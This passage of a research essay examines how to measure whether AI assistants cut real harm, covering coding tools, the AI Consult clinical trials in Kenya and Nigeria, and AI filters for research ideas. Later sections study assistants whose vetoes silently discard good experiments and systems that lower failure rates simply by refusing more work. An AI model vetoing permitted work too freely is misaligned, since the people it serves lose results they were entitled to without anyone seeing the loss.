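Padmakumar and colleagues tested the score on 40 experienced developers who built small web applications with any AI tools they liked. Half had one hour and half had four. Earlier research had found that people rely more on tools when short of time, and the average score was higher in the one-hour group (0.451 against 0.308). Two more familiar measures, the share of AI-written code that developers kept and their own ratings of mental effort, did not differ clearly between the groups.

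Developers with higher scores generally did worse on ten questions about how their finished program worked, so they would probably be worse at noticing a mistake in it later. But some developers relied heavily on AI and still understood their program well. They had used the AI to learn about things they did not already know how to do.

We therefore cannot tell from the score alone that people have stopped checking. In an example on the *Offloading Score* web page, a developer accepts an AI tool's changes to make a game work on a phone. The example lists nine steps that this would have taken without AI, so the tool saved 89% of the work at that point. Some of those steps are checks, such as trying the game at different screen sizes and running the automatic tests. The developer later did both anyway, so the tool had replaced writing the code but not checking it.

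To study backup checks, a company could count only the checking steps. If people would have made five checks without the assistant and now make two, the score for checking alone is 0.6. The five is an estimate. Participants in the study rated more than 85% of the imagined steps as plausible, but a busy developer would not always have taken a plausible step. A recording also can't show whether someone thought through a design before typing, or how carefully they read the code on the screen.

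### Counting catches before and after

These changes can be large enough to cancel much of an assistant's benefit. Suppose that in the software example, automatic tests remove 40% of the mistakes that reach them and colleagues then remove half of the rest, for a total of 70%, as before. Suppose also that once the assistant is in use, the tests work equally well, but colleagues' checking worsens in the same proportion as in Shi et al.'s study with Sonnet, so that they remove 28% of the mistakes that reach them instead of 50%.

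| | No assistant | With assistant, colleagues as careful as before | With assistant, colleagues less careful | Assistant switched off, colleagues still less careful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removed after the assistant's warnings | 0 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Removed by automatic tests | 40 | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Removed by colleagues | 30 | 15 | 8 | 17 |
| Mistakes left at release | 30 | 15 | 22 | 43 |

The assistant makes 50 corrections whether or not colleagues become less careful. But if they do, the finished software has eight fewer mistakes than it would have had without the assistant, rather than 15 fewer.

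The last column shows what would happen if the assistant broke down for a week. Mistakes at release would rise from 22 to 43 per 1,000 changes. Of those 21 extra mistakes, 13 would get through only because colleagues had become less careful, so it would be wrong to credit the assistant with preventing all 21. The company can use the 21 to estimate the harm from a sudden breakdown, and the remaining eight to judge whether adopting the assistant was worthwhile.

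A trial that switches the assistant on and off for individual changes would also give an estimate closer to 21 than to eight, because the same colleagues review both groups of changes and any loss of care affects both. This is another reason to randomise whole teams, so that the comparison teams keep their old way of working.

Comparing catches before and after the assistant arrives can also make colleagues seem less careful than they are. In the table, their catches fall from 30 to 15 even when they are just as careful as before, because fewer mistakes reach them. A manager who saw only that drop might blame them. A better measure is the share they catch of the mistakes that reach them, which the company can estimate by planting mistakes after the assistant's review. With about 75 planted mistakes in each group of teams, the company would have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in that share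 from 50% to 28%.

Adding up everyone's catches is safer, but only if people keep making the same number of mistakes. Suppose programmers also become careless and make 120 mistakes instead of 100. If the assistant, the less careful colleagues and the tests catch the same shares as before, they remove 94 mistakes, compared with 70 before the assistant arrived. Total catches rise by 24, but mistakes left at release fall only from 30 to 26.

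The company may be able to protect its backup check by changing what colleagues see. Shi et al. cite earlier research in which people relied on AI more appropriately when they saw the evidence it had found but not its verdict. They also suggest, but did not test, asking people for their own judgement before showing them any advice. The company could have colleagues review a random tenth of the changes before they see the assistant's warnings. This would take extra time, but it would give colleagues some practice at checking unaided. The company could also compare their list of mistakes with the assistant's to work out how many of the assistant's catches a colleague would have made anyway.

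## Do fewer mistakes mean less harm?

In the software example, one in five of the mistakes that get past every check does harm, but the real share will vary by type of work. Researchers studied the link between mistakes and harm at Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi, where they tested the same AI assistant twice in 2025. In the first study, they mainly counted mistakes and found fewer with the assistant. In the second, they counted patients whose treatment failed and could not show that there were fewer with the assistant.

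### How AI Consult works

Penda's patients usually see a clinical officer, who has a three-year diploma instead of a medical degree. The officer types notes into an electronic record. Each time the officer finishes an important part, such as the diagnosis or the list of medicines, an assistant called AI Consult sends the notes so far and a summary of the relevant treatment guidelines to OpenAI's GPT-4o. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggestion, in under three seconds on average.

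Green means the model flagged no concerns. Yellow means it flagged a moderate concern, which the officer can open or ignore. Red means it flagged a serious one. The officer must acknowledge a red flag before going on, but can still leave the plan unchanged.

NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* describes a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. The officer, Vyonne Njeri, thought the boy had a cold until a yellow alert flagged his fast heart rate and recommended checking his heart. Njeri then heard a whoosh through the stethoscope, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect.

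Penda had to work out when the tool should alert clinical officers. Penda first considered checking the notes when a patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory, but by then the officer had often explained the plan and found it awkward to change it. Penda also raised the threshold for red alerts about gaps in a patient's history because the tool was producing too many of these alerts.

### Counting errors in the notes

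*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) covers 39,849 visits to 15 Penda clinics between January 30 and April 18, 2025. OpenAI paid for the study, and several of its staff were co-authors. Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of the officers at each clinic. For the other half, it ran without showing its alerts, so the researchers could see which ones those officers would have received.

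A panel of 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, then read the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which officers had the tool. They scored the history and examination, the tests, the diagnosis and the treatment from 1 to 5, with a 1 or 2 counting as an error. For example, a treatment plan could get a 2 for an antibiotic that acted on more kinds of bacteria than necessary, and a 1 for including an antibiotic when nothing in the notes called for one. The table gives the results from March 1 onwards, after officers had had a month to get used to the tool.

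| Part of the visit | Fall in errors | 95% interval | Visits per error avoided | Errors avoided per 400,000 visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 31.8% | 21.9% to 40.5% | 11.3 | 35,383 |
| Tests | 10.3% | 1.0% to 18.8% | 27.8 | 14,388 |
| Diagnosis | 16.0% | 6.9% to 24.2% | 18.1 | 22,102 |
| Treatment | 12.7% | 6.8% to 18.3% | 13.9 | 28,880 |

The last column is the source of the study's best-known claim, that the tool would avoid diagnostic errors in 22,000 visits a year and treatment errors in 29,000. Korom and colleagues divided Penda's 400,000 annual visits by the number of visits it took to avoid one error. This assumes that the tool works equally well in every visit. But the 400,000 seem to include kinds of visits that the study left out, such as dental appointments and requests for over-the-counter medicine. These and visits in which the patient never saw a clinical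 officer made up 36% of all visits during the study. If the tool avoided no errors in them, the yearly totals would be about 14,000 and 18,000.

The physicians often disagreed about what was an error. When two of them read the same notes, their agreement on treatment errors was not far above chance (kappa 0.22). Random disagreement tends to hide a difference between two groups rather than create one, so it does not explain the result.

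A shared preference for fuller notes might explain part of it. By the end of the study, the typical note was about 600 characters with the tool and 490 without it. Some of the clearest improvements were in what officers wrote down. For instance, the share of visits with no record of a relevant physical examination fell from 45.2% to 34.3%. But inappropriate medicines also fell, from 59.4% to 52.3% of visits, and probably incorrect main diagnoses fell from 26.5% to 23.2%. The rates of missing medicines and wrong doses hardly changed.

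Korom and colleagues also had AI models rate the notes. Treatment errors fell by 21.5% in GPT-4.1's ratings, compared with 12.7% in the physicians'. The researchers acknowledge that the difference may be because an AI model had helped to shape the notes.

The study's data on patients were much weaker. About a week after their visits, 3.8% of patients whose officers had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of other patients. Chance could easily produce that difference, and only about 39% of patients answered.

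Whether patients seek care elsewhere can also be a misleading measure of good care. When the physicians judged a patient's medicines inappropriate, the patient was less likely to seek care outside Penda (7.9% versus 12.3%). Korom and colleagues suggest that patients were reacting to whether they got the medicine they felt they needed. If so, an assistant that reduces needless antibiotic prescriptions could lead more patients to seek care elsewhere.

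### Counting patients whose treatment failed

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial at 16 Penda clinics from April 22 to July 16, 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 52 clinical officers to work with AI Consult and 51 to work without it, and analysed 9,347 patients.

Research assistants who did not know which officers had the tool phoned patients 3 and 14 days after their visits. Treatment counted as failed if the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned emergency or higher-level care, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis or a life-threatening event. Two members of a panel of six Kenyan family physicians reviewed each reported event.

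Treatment failed for 102 of the 4,693 patients whose officers had the tool (2.2%) and 94 of the 4,654 whose officers did not (2.0%). But after the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and between officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77, 95% interval 0.55 to 1.08).

The raw and adjusted figures probably point in opposite directions because the two groups of patients were distributed differently across the clinics. The Zimmerman clinic treated 1,088 patients in the tool's group and 401 in the other group, while the Pipeline clinic treated 90 in the tool's group and 585 in the other. The table uses two invented clinics to show how this could reverse the result.

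| | Failures with the tool | Failures without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A, with sicker patients | 30 of 1,000 (3%) | 16 of 400 (4%) |
| Clinic B, with healthier patients | 3 of 400 (0.75%) | 10 of 1,000 (1%) |
| Both clinics together | 33 of 1,400 (2.4%) | 26 of 1,400 (1.9%) |

The tool cuts the failure rate by a quarter in each clinic, but the combined rate is higher with the tool because most of the patients seen with it are at the clinic where failures are common. In the real trial, the estimates favoured the tool at 14 of the 16 clinics. This count is weaker evidence than it seems, because the statistical model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the average for all of them.

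The adjusted figure is fairer because it mainly compares patients at the same clinics, but neither figure shows an effect. The raw difference is about 1.5 failures per 1,000 patients, well within what chance would produce. The adjusted estimate is five fewer failures per 1,000, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more. NPR reported "a 23% decrease in treatment failures", but that is the adjusted change in the odds, and in the raw counts more patients in the tool's group failed treatment.

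### Better ratings, similar prescriptions

The panel also rated the notes from 2,000 visits. With the tool, the odds of a better rating were 74% higher for the diagnosis, 71% higher for the treatment plan and 68% higher for completeness. The officers' notes improved in both studies, according to two separate groups of physicians.

Specific measures of prescribing did not clearly change. Officers prescribed antibiotics to 76% of feverish patients with the tool and 79% without it, and Agweyu and colleagues classed the decision as correct for 42% and 46% respectively. They also found no clear difference in the use of malaria drugs, new diagnoses of high blood pressure or the detection of malnutrition in children. Some of these comparisons involved few patients (only 315 had a fever), so the trial could have missed a moderate effect.

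Spending on antibiotics was about $0.15 lower per patient with the tool (interval $0.04 to $0.25), possibly because officers chose cheaper antibiotics. The saving is more than the $0.04 per patient that Penda paid to run the model, but that figure excludes the cost of building and maintaining the tool. The researchers had not planned this comparison, so it needs confirmation.

The panel then reviewed 1,000 red alerts. It judged the advice definitely safe and appropriate in 49.4% of them, mostly so in 42.4%, and at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate in 4.2%. It was neutral about the rest. Officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel thought 71.6% of these decisions were unjustified.

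An alert about a missing temperature reading can be safe and appropriate even if the officer's plan was right, so the 92% is not the tool's precision. The ratings also don't measure its recall, because the panel reviewed only visits with a red alert.

### Why patients did not clearly benefit

One explanation is that too few treatments failed for the trial to detect a benefit. Agweyu and colleagues designed it to detect a halving of the failure rate, from 2% to 1%. If the rate had instead fallen by 13%, about as much as treatment errors did in the earlier study, a trial of this size would have had only about a 12% chance of detecting the change. An 80% chance would have required roughly 130,000 patients. The most serious outcomes were rarer still, with 14 patients in the tool's group and 17 in the other admitted to hospital or dying. Simulations showed that detecting a modest difference in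 such events could take more than 100,000 patients.

Two cases from the earlier study suggest that AI Consult could prevent serious harm. Penda staff filed safety reports about two patients who died, one in each group. The tool had produced red alerts for both. One patient was a young adult with chest pain, whose officer could not see the alerts because the tool was running silently. The other was an infant with low oxygen, and it is unclear whether the officer saw the advice to give oxygen. Korom and colleagues judged that both deaths might have been prevented if the officers had followed the alerts.

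Another explanation is that most patients recover whatever the officer does. Alastair Denniston, one of the trial's researchers, points out in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* that many conditions seen in primary care clear up by themselves. The two studies together support this. Korom and colleagues' figures imply that about 57% of visits without the tool had a treatment error, while only 2% of such patients in the trial had a treatment failure. Even if errors had caused every failure, only about one error in 28 would have led to a failure, far fewer than the one in five assumed in the software example. The tool avoided about 72 treatment errors per 1,000 visits. Unless those errors were more dangerous than average, avoiding them would prevent at most about 2.5 failures per 1,000 patients, too few for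 this trial to detect.

Some harm also takes longer than 14 days to appear. If Njeri had sent the boy with the heart defect home, he might have recovered from his cold and counted as a success.

The tool may also have helped less than it could have because officers followed only part of its advice. In the earlier study, treatment errors fell by just 4.3% in the first month. After Penda began coaching officers and showing them how often they left red alerts unresolved compared with their colleagues, the reduction grew to 12.7%. The trial added no such incentives.

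But following more of the advice helps only if officers can tell good advice from bad. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (2026) reviewed 1,469 records from Kenyan clinics in 2024, before Penda introduced the current version. In 118 of them, a risk in the officer's first draft was completely gone from the final notes. In 115, the model had made a harmful recommendation, and 67 of those recommendations ended up in the final notes. Counting only the 118 would overstate the benefit because it would leave out the harmful recommendations, and trials have to measure the net effect for the same reason.

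Agweyu and colleagues suggest that Penda's clinics may already have been too good for the tool to make much difference, since Penda regularly audits its officers' work and gives them feedback. The 57% error rate makes this harder to believe, if the physicians' ratings are right. But the comparison group may still have been unusually good, because many of its officers had probably just been using AI Consult. The trial began in the same network four days after the earlier study ended. Korom and colleagues found that officers with the tool learned to avoid triggering red alerts, and those who later joined the comparison group may have kept the habit.

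Finally, physicians who judge care by reading notes may be rewarding better notes rather than better care. An antibiotic prescription looks unjustified if the officer forgot to write down the symptom that called for it. If the officer records the symptom, the prescription looks correct, even though the patient gets the same drug.

### A physician who sees the same patient

*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) tested this last explanation at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria. Community health workers examined 660 patients and wrote a plan for each. An AI model commented on the plan, and the worker could then revise it. Next, a physician examined the same patient independently and provided the actual treatment. The physician later compared the worker's two plans without knowing which was revised. A labelling error made the order of the plans unreliable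 in the first weeks, so the researchers used these comparisons for only 491 patients.

The workers changed their diagnosis in 41% of cases and their prescriptions in 54%. They overwhelmingly found the advice helpful. University physicians who read a sample of the notes preferred the revised plans. But the physicians who had examined the patients saw little or no improvement, and the revised plans were no closer to their own plans than the original ones were.

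Laboratory tests for malaria, anaemia and urinary tract infection gave a similar result. The AI's advice led workers to order fewer malaria tests that would have come back negative, but more such tests for the other two conditions. It did not significantly increase the number of real cases they would have found. The model made 3.75 recommendations per patient, and workers followed about a third of them. They chose the ones that brought their plans closer to the physician's only slightly more often than they would have by chance.

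This is strong evidence that reading notes can give more favourable results than seeing patients, but it does not prove that the same thing happened in Kenya, where the tool was different and the officers had more training. The Nigerian health workers also knew that a physician would treat every patient, so they may have taken less care over their revisions. Because the physicians treated everyone, the study cannot show whether the AI's advice would have changed patients' health.

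Few trials have measured both mistakes and harm. The University of Birmingham describes the Kenyan trial as one of the first to test whether generative AI improves outcomes for patients. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which cardiologists using an AI model called AMIE made fewer errors and produced assessments that reviewers preferred. Given the results from Kano, it would be useful to know whether a cardiologist who had examined the same patients would agree with the reviewers.

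### Studies that could separate the explanations

More than one of these explanations may be true, but they predict different things.

| Explanation | What it predicts | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Too few failures | The benefit becomes clear with more patients | Repeat the trial on a much larger scale |
| Most patients recover anyway | The benefit is concentrated among patients in danger | Enrol only high-risk patients and follow them for longer |
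| Officers follow only part of the advice | Coaching reduces failures as well as errors | Give every clinic the tool, but coach officers at only half of them, chosen at random |
| The clinics were already good | The benefit is larger where care is worse | Run the trial in clinics with fewer staff and no regular audits |
| Ratings reward better notes | Physicians who examine the patients see less improvement than those who read the notes | Have a second physician examine a random sample of patients |

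Coaching has to be assigned at random because a simple comparison of followed and ignored alerts would be misleading. Officers may follow advice more often when a patient looks very ill, which would make following it seem dangerous. Or the most careful officers may follow it more often, which would make the advice seem more useful than it is.

Enrolling high-risk patients would also make the trial much smaller. If the tool prevents a quarter of treatment failures, a trial of ordinary patients would need about 32,000 people to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. If one in ten high-risk patients would fail treatment without the tool, a trial of them would need only about 6,000. Nurses could select these patients before the officer sees them, for instance infants with a fever or adults with an abnormal heart rate. The result would apply only to patients like these, but they are the ones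 a missed mistake is most likely to hurt.

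## Was the rejected idea really bad?

A warning about a research idea is harder to check than a warning about code or a prescription. People can, at least in principle, test the program or follow up the patient. But if a researcher drops an experiment because an assistant says it will not work, nobody finds out whether the assistant was right. The researcher may have saved a month of work or lost a discovery, and the laboratory's records do not show which.

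Drug regulators have the same problem, and people have argued about it for decades. When a regulator approves a harmful drug, doctors can identify the victims, and inquiries and lawsuits follow, but when it rejects a good drug, the patients the drug would have saved never find out. Scannell and Bosley (2016), in *When Quality Beats Quantity*, note that agencies such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) often aim to minimise the share of approvals that turn out to be mistakes. Critics think this makes the agencies too cautious.

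Both defenders and critics of the FDA's caution have used evidence from other countries. Around 1960 an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, delayed approval of the sedative thalidomide by asking for more data. We know she was right because the drug was sold in other countries, where it caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies. In the 1970s the pharmacologist William Wardell used the same kind of comparison to criticize the FDA, showing that many useful drugs had reached British patients before American ones. A laboratory that drops an idea usually can't make such a comparison, because it has no similar case in which the idea was tried.

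### Why a filter can be worth more than new ideas

Suppose a laboratory has 200 ideas for improving an AI model, and 40 of them would work. The laboratory has only enough computing power to test 80. If it picks 80 at random, about 16 will work. Another 200 ideas of the same quality wouldn't help, because the laboratory could still test only 80, and about 16 of those would work.

Suppose an assistant reads the original 200 ideas and approves 80% of the good ones and 30% of the bad ones. The laboratory then tests 32 good ideas and 48 bad ones. It has twice as many successes as before, with the same ideas and computing power.

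This situation is becoming common because AI agents can write a new experiment in minutes, while running it may take days. *AI Research Preference Models* (Foster, Al Omari and colleagues, 2026) tested a filter on an automated researcher, an AI agent that proposes, runs and reports experiments with little human help. The agent had 24 hours on one powerful chip for each of 20 machine-learning tasks. Normally it writes one new version of its program, runs it, and builds on the best version so far. For the test, it wrote 15 versions at each step, and a language model compared them in a knockout tournament to choose one to run.

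The filter raised the agent's average score from 0.684 to 0.711, on a scale where 1 matches the best published result. When the filter could first run small pilot experiments, the score rose to 0.729. With either version of the filter, the agent matched in about 15 hours what it had achieved in 24 hours without one. The same model wrote the programs and judged them, so a more capable judge does not explain the improvement.

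Foster and colleagues also measured what the filter had missed. In separate runs, they tested all 15 versions at every step and kept the best, without counting the extra time against the agent, which produced a score of 0.748. Choosing by reading alone captured about 42% of the possible gain, and choosing with pilot experiments captured about 70%. The 0.748 is not a true maximum, because a version that scores badly at first may become the best program after several improvements.

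### What a second veto does

To avoid wasted experiments, a laboratory might add a second reviewer and run only the ideas that both approve. *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) calls this kind of arrangement a hierarchy and compares it with a "polyarchy", in which an idea rejected by one reviewer goes to another and needs only one approval. The two economists had companies and government bureaus in mind, but the same mathematics applies to research ideas.

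If a reviewer approves an idea with probability *p*, two independent reviewers both approve it with probability *p*², and at least one approves it with probability *p*(2 − *p*). The table applies these formulas to the 200 ideas, assuming that the reviewers are as good as the assistant and that the laboratory can pay for every experiment they approve. The last two columns give the value of the successes minus the cost of all the experiments, measured in experiments.

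| Rule | Good ideas run, of 40 | Bad ideas run, of 160 | Net value if a success is worth 5 experiments | Net value if a success is worth 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 32 | 48 | 80 | 240 |
| Both of two must approve | 25.6 | 14.4 | 88 | 216 |
| Either of two can approve | 38.4 | 81.6 | 72 | 264 |

Adding a veto stops about 34 bad ideas and about six good ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much a success is worth. As Sah and Stiglitz explain in the 1985 working paper, the two rules differ only in how they treat ideas with mixed reviews. Here 80 ideas get mixed reviews, and about 13 of them are good. Running all 80 is worthwhile if a success is worth more than 6.25 experiments.

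In practice, the laboratory could count the experiments that the veto avoided and see that a larger share of the remaining ones succeeded (64% instead of 40%). It would not see the six lost ideas, so the veto would look better than it was.

The calculation assumes that the reviewers make independent mistakes. If the second reviewer is a copy of the first, its veto changes nothing. The calculation also assumes that reviewers are equally strict under both rules. Sah and Stiglitz found that reviewers should be stricter when one approval is enough, because nobody will recheck their approvals and some of the ideas they see have already failed elsewhere. With strictness adjusted this way, in an example where a good project gains as much as a bad one loses, giving rejected projects a second chance was better than the veto whenever fewer than half the projects were good. If the reviewers' strictness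 were fixed, as in the table, the veto would be better under the same conditions.

An assistant can work under either rule. It has a veto if it can block an experiment that a researcher wants to run. An idea gets a second chance if both the researcher and the assistant must reject it before it is dropped. Sah and Stiglitz's later paper, *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (1988), also accounts for the cost of reviews, which limits how many reviewers are worth having.

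### A better screen or a bigger one

Drug companies filter candidates on a much larger scale. During the 1980s and 1990s, new methods let each chemist make perhaps 800 times as many drug-like molecules a year, and it later became about ten times cheaper to test them. Yet the inflation-adjusted R&D cost per new drug rose nearly 100-fold between 1950 and 2010. Scannell and Bosley suggest that companies came to rely on screens that were faster but worse at predicting what would work in patients.

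Their model gives each candidate two scores. *Y* is its result on the screen, which could be a laboratory test or an expert's gut feeling, and *R* is how well it would do in the end, for instance in clinical trials. Both scores follow a bell curve. The correlation between them, *ρ*, is the screen's *predictive validity*. A company pursues a candidate if *Y* is above one threshold, and the candidate succeeds if *R* is above another. The share of pursued candidates that succeed is

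P(*Y* and *R* are both above their thresholds) / P(*Y* is above its threshold)

A company that can screen more candidates can set a higher threshold for *Y*. The table shows how many of the pursued candidates would succeed under the model if 1% of all candidates were good enough.

| Predictive validity | Company pursues the best 1 in 1,000 | Company pursues the best 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.3% | 2.6% |
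| 0.2 | 4.6% | 5.9% |
| 0.5 | 23% | 35% |
| 0.6 | 35% | 52% |

At a validity of 0.1, screening ten times as many candidates for each one pursued hardly helps, while raising the validity to 0.2 doubles the success rate. At a validity of 0.5, an increase of 0.1 helps about as much as screening ten times as many candidates. Scannell and Bosley found that over much of the range they examined, a gain of 0.1 in validity had a larger effect than a tenfold increase in the number screened, and they say such a gain could sometimes offset a 100-fold change. They think most people in drug discovery would regard a difference of 0.1 as too small to notice.

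They also modelled several screens in a row, each passing the top 10%, in a population where 10% of candidates were good. One screen with a validity of 0.9 had to examine 14 candidates for each good one it found. Two screens with a validity of 0.7 needed 33, and three with a validity of 0.6 needed 70. Those 70 candidates would include seven good ones on average, so the three screens together rejected about 86% of the good candidates. A research group that puts every idea past a cautious assistant, a sceptical colleague and a budget committee may be losing good ideas in the same way.

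The model shows what falling validity could do, but it doesn't prove that this is why drugs became so expensive. Scannell and Bosley present that explanation as a hypothesis. Companies rarely know a screen's validity, because they follow up only the candidates that pass. To measure it properly, they would also have to follow up some that fail.

### Running some of the rejects

The laboratory with 200 ideas could estimate how many good ones its assistant rejected by running a random sample of the 120 rejects. If it ran 12 and one succeeded, it would estimate that about ten of the 120 were good. The true number in the example is eight, so the estimate is close, but partly by luck. One success in 12 is consistent with anything from one to about 44 good ideas among the rejects.

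The estimate becomes more precise as the laboratory repeats the exercise. If, after ten batches of 200 ideas, ten of the 120 sampled rejects succeed, the plausible range narrows to roughly 5 to 17 good ideas lost per batch.

Rejecting 120 ideas and running 12 of them anyway saves 108 experiments. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used records of 2,653 machine-learning experiments that took an average of 65 hours on a high-end chip. At that rate, the laboratory saves about 7,000 chip-hours. One of the 12 ideas succeeded, which suggests that about ten of the 120 would have, so the laboratory loses about nine successes. Compared with running everything, the rejections were worthwhile if a success is worth less than 12 experiments. But if 44 of the rejected ideas were good, a success would have to be worth less than about 2.5 experiments. With one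 batch, the laboratory can't tell whether the assistant is too strict.

The effect of rejecting ideas also depends on how the laboratory uses the computing power it saves. If it can generate 270 more ideas of the same quality, the assistant will approve 108 of them, and about 43 of those will work. Running the remaining 108 rejects instead would produce only about nine successes. Losing some good ideas is therefore acceptable when the laboratory has plenty of others, but it should reject fewer when it has few.

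The sample of rejected ideas has to be random. If researchers choose the ones they find most promising, they will probably overestimate how many good ideas the assistant rejects. Whoever runs the experiments should not know which ideas the assistant rejected, since people may put less effort into an idea they expect to fail. If the assistant gives scores, the laboratory can sample borderline ideas more heavily. For example, it might test eight of 40 borderline rejects, counting each success as five, and four of 80 clear rejects, counting each success as 20. This gives a more precise estimate if most of the good ideas the assistant rejects are borderline.

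The results would also help the laboratory decide when the assistant should give a warning. OpenAI's formula for the value of a warning includes the loss when nobody runs a good experiment, but someone has to estimate how often that happens. A laboratory whose agents do alignment research would need the same estimate.

### Can AI tell which ideas will work?

People are not very good at judging an idea before it has been carried out. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), 43 researchers spent an average of 103 hours each carrying out an idea about how to prompt language models. Human experts had written 19 of the ideas and an AI system the other 24. The researchers chose a topic, and the organisers assigned the idea at random. Reviewers had rated the ideas on paper in an earlier study, and 58 reviewers then rated the finished projects without knowing where the ideas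 came from.

| Average score out of 10 | Before the work | After the work |
|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness, human ideas | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| Effectiveness, AI ideas | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall, human ideas | 4.60 | 3.97 |
| Overall, AI ideas | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on every measure that both sets of reviewers used. The human ideas ended up with higher scores, but with only 43 projects, that lead could be due to chance. More importantly for filtering, an idea's score on paper was in most cases only weakly correlated with its score after it was carried out. A laboratory that funded the highest-rated ideas would have favoured the AI ideas and gained nothing. Reviewers of the written ideas often assumed that the method would work, and they rarely noticed missing comparisons or a flawed experimental design.

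Si and colleagues used ideas from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now an old model, and their results may not hold outside research on prompting. But the human reviewers' difficulty in judging untested ideas depends less on the model's age.

An AI model trained on the results of past experiments may do better. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, collected pairs of competing ideas from conference papers and removed the results. They trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs to predict which idea had won on most of the benchmarks, let it search earlier papers, and tested it on 1,585 newer pairs. It was right 77% of the time. Models without this training did about as well as guessing.

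The comparison with people was much smaller. Twenty-five researchers judged 45 pairs in their own fields, five to each pair. Their majority verdicts were right for 22 pairs (48.9%), and the trained model was right for 29 (64.4%). When Wen and colleagues counted only the researcher who did best on each topic, the score was 27, just two pairs below the model's.

Wen and colleagues also checked whether the model relied on superficial clues. Adding a famous laboratory's name to the losing idea did not lead the model to pick it, though the model slightly favoured longer and more complicated ideas. On 33 pairs of unpublished ideas, from the same collection that Si and colleagues used, the model was right 21 times. Someone tossing a coin would do at least that well about 8% of the time. This test most resembles filtering in practice, because the model was trained on published papers, which seldom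 describe abandoned ideas.

The assistant in the example is about as accurate as the trained model was on published pairs. Given one good idea and one bad one, it would pick the good one about 75% of the time, choosing at random when it gave both the same verdict. If that rate fell to 64%, about the rate for the unpublished ideas, and the assistant still approved 80 ideas, it would reject about 15 of the 40 good ones instead of eight.

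Newer studies have confirmed that training on outcomes helps. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) trained a small model on pairs of ideas from public leaderboards. It chose correctly 77.1% of the time, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5 without that training. They suggest using such a model to shortlist ideas, but choosing from a long list is harder than comparing two. In *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a model that was right about 61.3% of pairs found the best program in a list only 31.1% of the time. Still, an agent that used these predictions to decide which programs to run reached good results six times faster.

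Wang and colleagues' experiments are especially informative because the researchers had run every candidate, including those a filter would have rejected. A language model looked at 16 possible changes to an AI system and picked three. The researchers then compared the best of its picks with the best of all 16. In one set of experiments on training a model to write code, random picks fell short of the best candidate by an average of 4.16 percentage points. The language model's picks fell short by 2.20 points, or by 0.83 points when it could read the results of 34 earlier experiments.

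Across five kinds of experiment, records of earlier results reduced the shortfall by an average of 58%. In one comparison of 13 models, the weakest model with records ranked candidates slightly better than the strongest model without them. Records from a different system also helped in most cases, but they can mislead, because a change that improves one system may make another worse. Wang and colleagues recommend keeping records of failed experiments. Records of rejected ideas that a laboratory tests anyway would also be useful, because they would give the filter examples of its mistakes.

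### When refusing to publish counts as a success

An assistant can also stop a study after the work is done. Zhu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need*, tested HLER (Human-in-the-Loop Economic Research), a system in which AI agents propose a question, plan an analysis and write a paper on social or health data. Fixed code prepares the data and calculates the results. A person must approve the question, the method and the decision to publish.

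The researchers ran HLER 100 times and compared those runs with 100 others in which the same AI model also wrote the code for the data and calculations, and nobody had to approve anything. Three experts looked for critical defects, such as an impossible question or a conclusion that the results did not support. They found at least one in 72% of the unsupervised runs and 16% of the HLER runs.

Part of the difference arises because the researchers counted a run as a success in containing failure if the person in charge found a serious flaw and refused to publish. In one run, HLER studied whether a Chinese rural health insurance scheme had reduced inflammation by comparing rural and urban residents. The method works only if the two groups were following similar trends before the scheme began, and a test showed that they were not. The AI reviewers at first played this down, but the person in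 charge declined to publish.

This way of counting gives credit for preventing a mistake even when no paper is published, which most evaluations would not do. If every refusal counted as a failure, the system would score better by publishing the flawed study with more careful wording. The refusal in the insurance case is also easier to check than a question the person turns down at the start, because the failed test is on file for another economist to look at, while the dropped question has no results.

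A system can lower its failure rate just by refusing more studies. Suppose one system publishes 80 studies out of 100, 16 of them flawed, while another publishes only ten, all sound. As a share of all 100 studies, the first system's failure rate is 16% and the second's is 0%, but the first has produced 64 sound studies to the second's ten. Even if the second system refused 50 good studies, its failure rate would still be zero.

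The unsupervised system could not refuse to publish, so the same flaw could count as a failure there and a success in HLER. The experts separately rated whether each run's method could support a claim about cause and effect, and found that it could not in 69% of the unsupervised runs and 35% of the HLER runs. HLER's rate was about half the unsupervised system's on this measure, whereas its overall failure rate was 78% lower. At least 19 HLER runs had inadequate methods but did not count as failures, in some cases probably because the person in charge had refused to publish. The experts were not told which system had produced each run, but a recorded refusal would have revealed that it was HLER.

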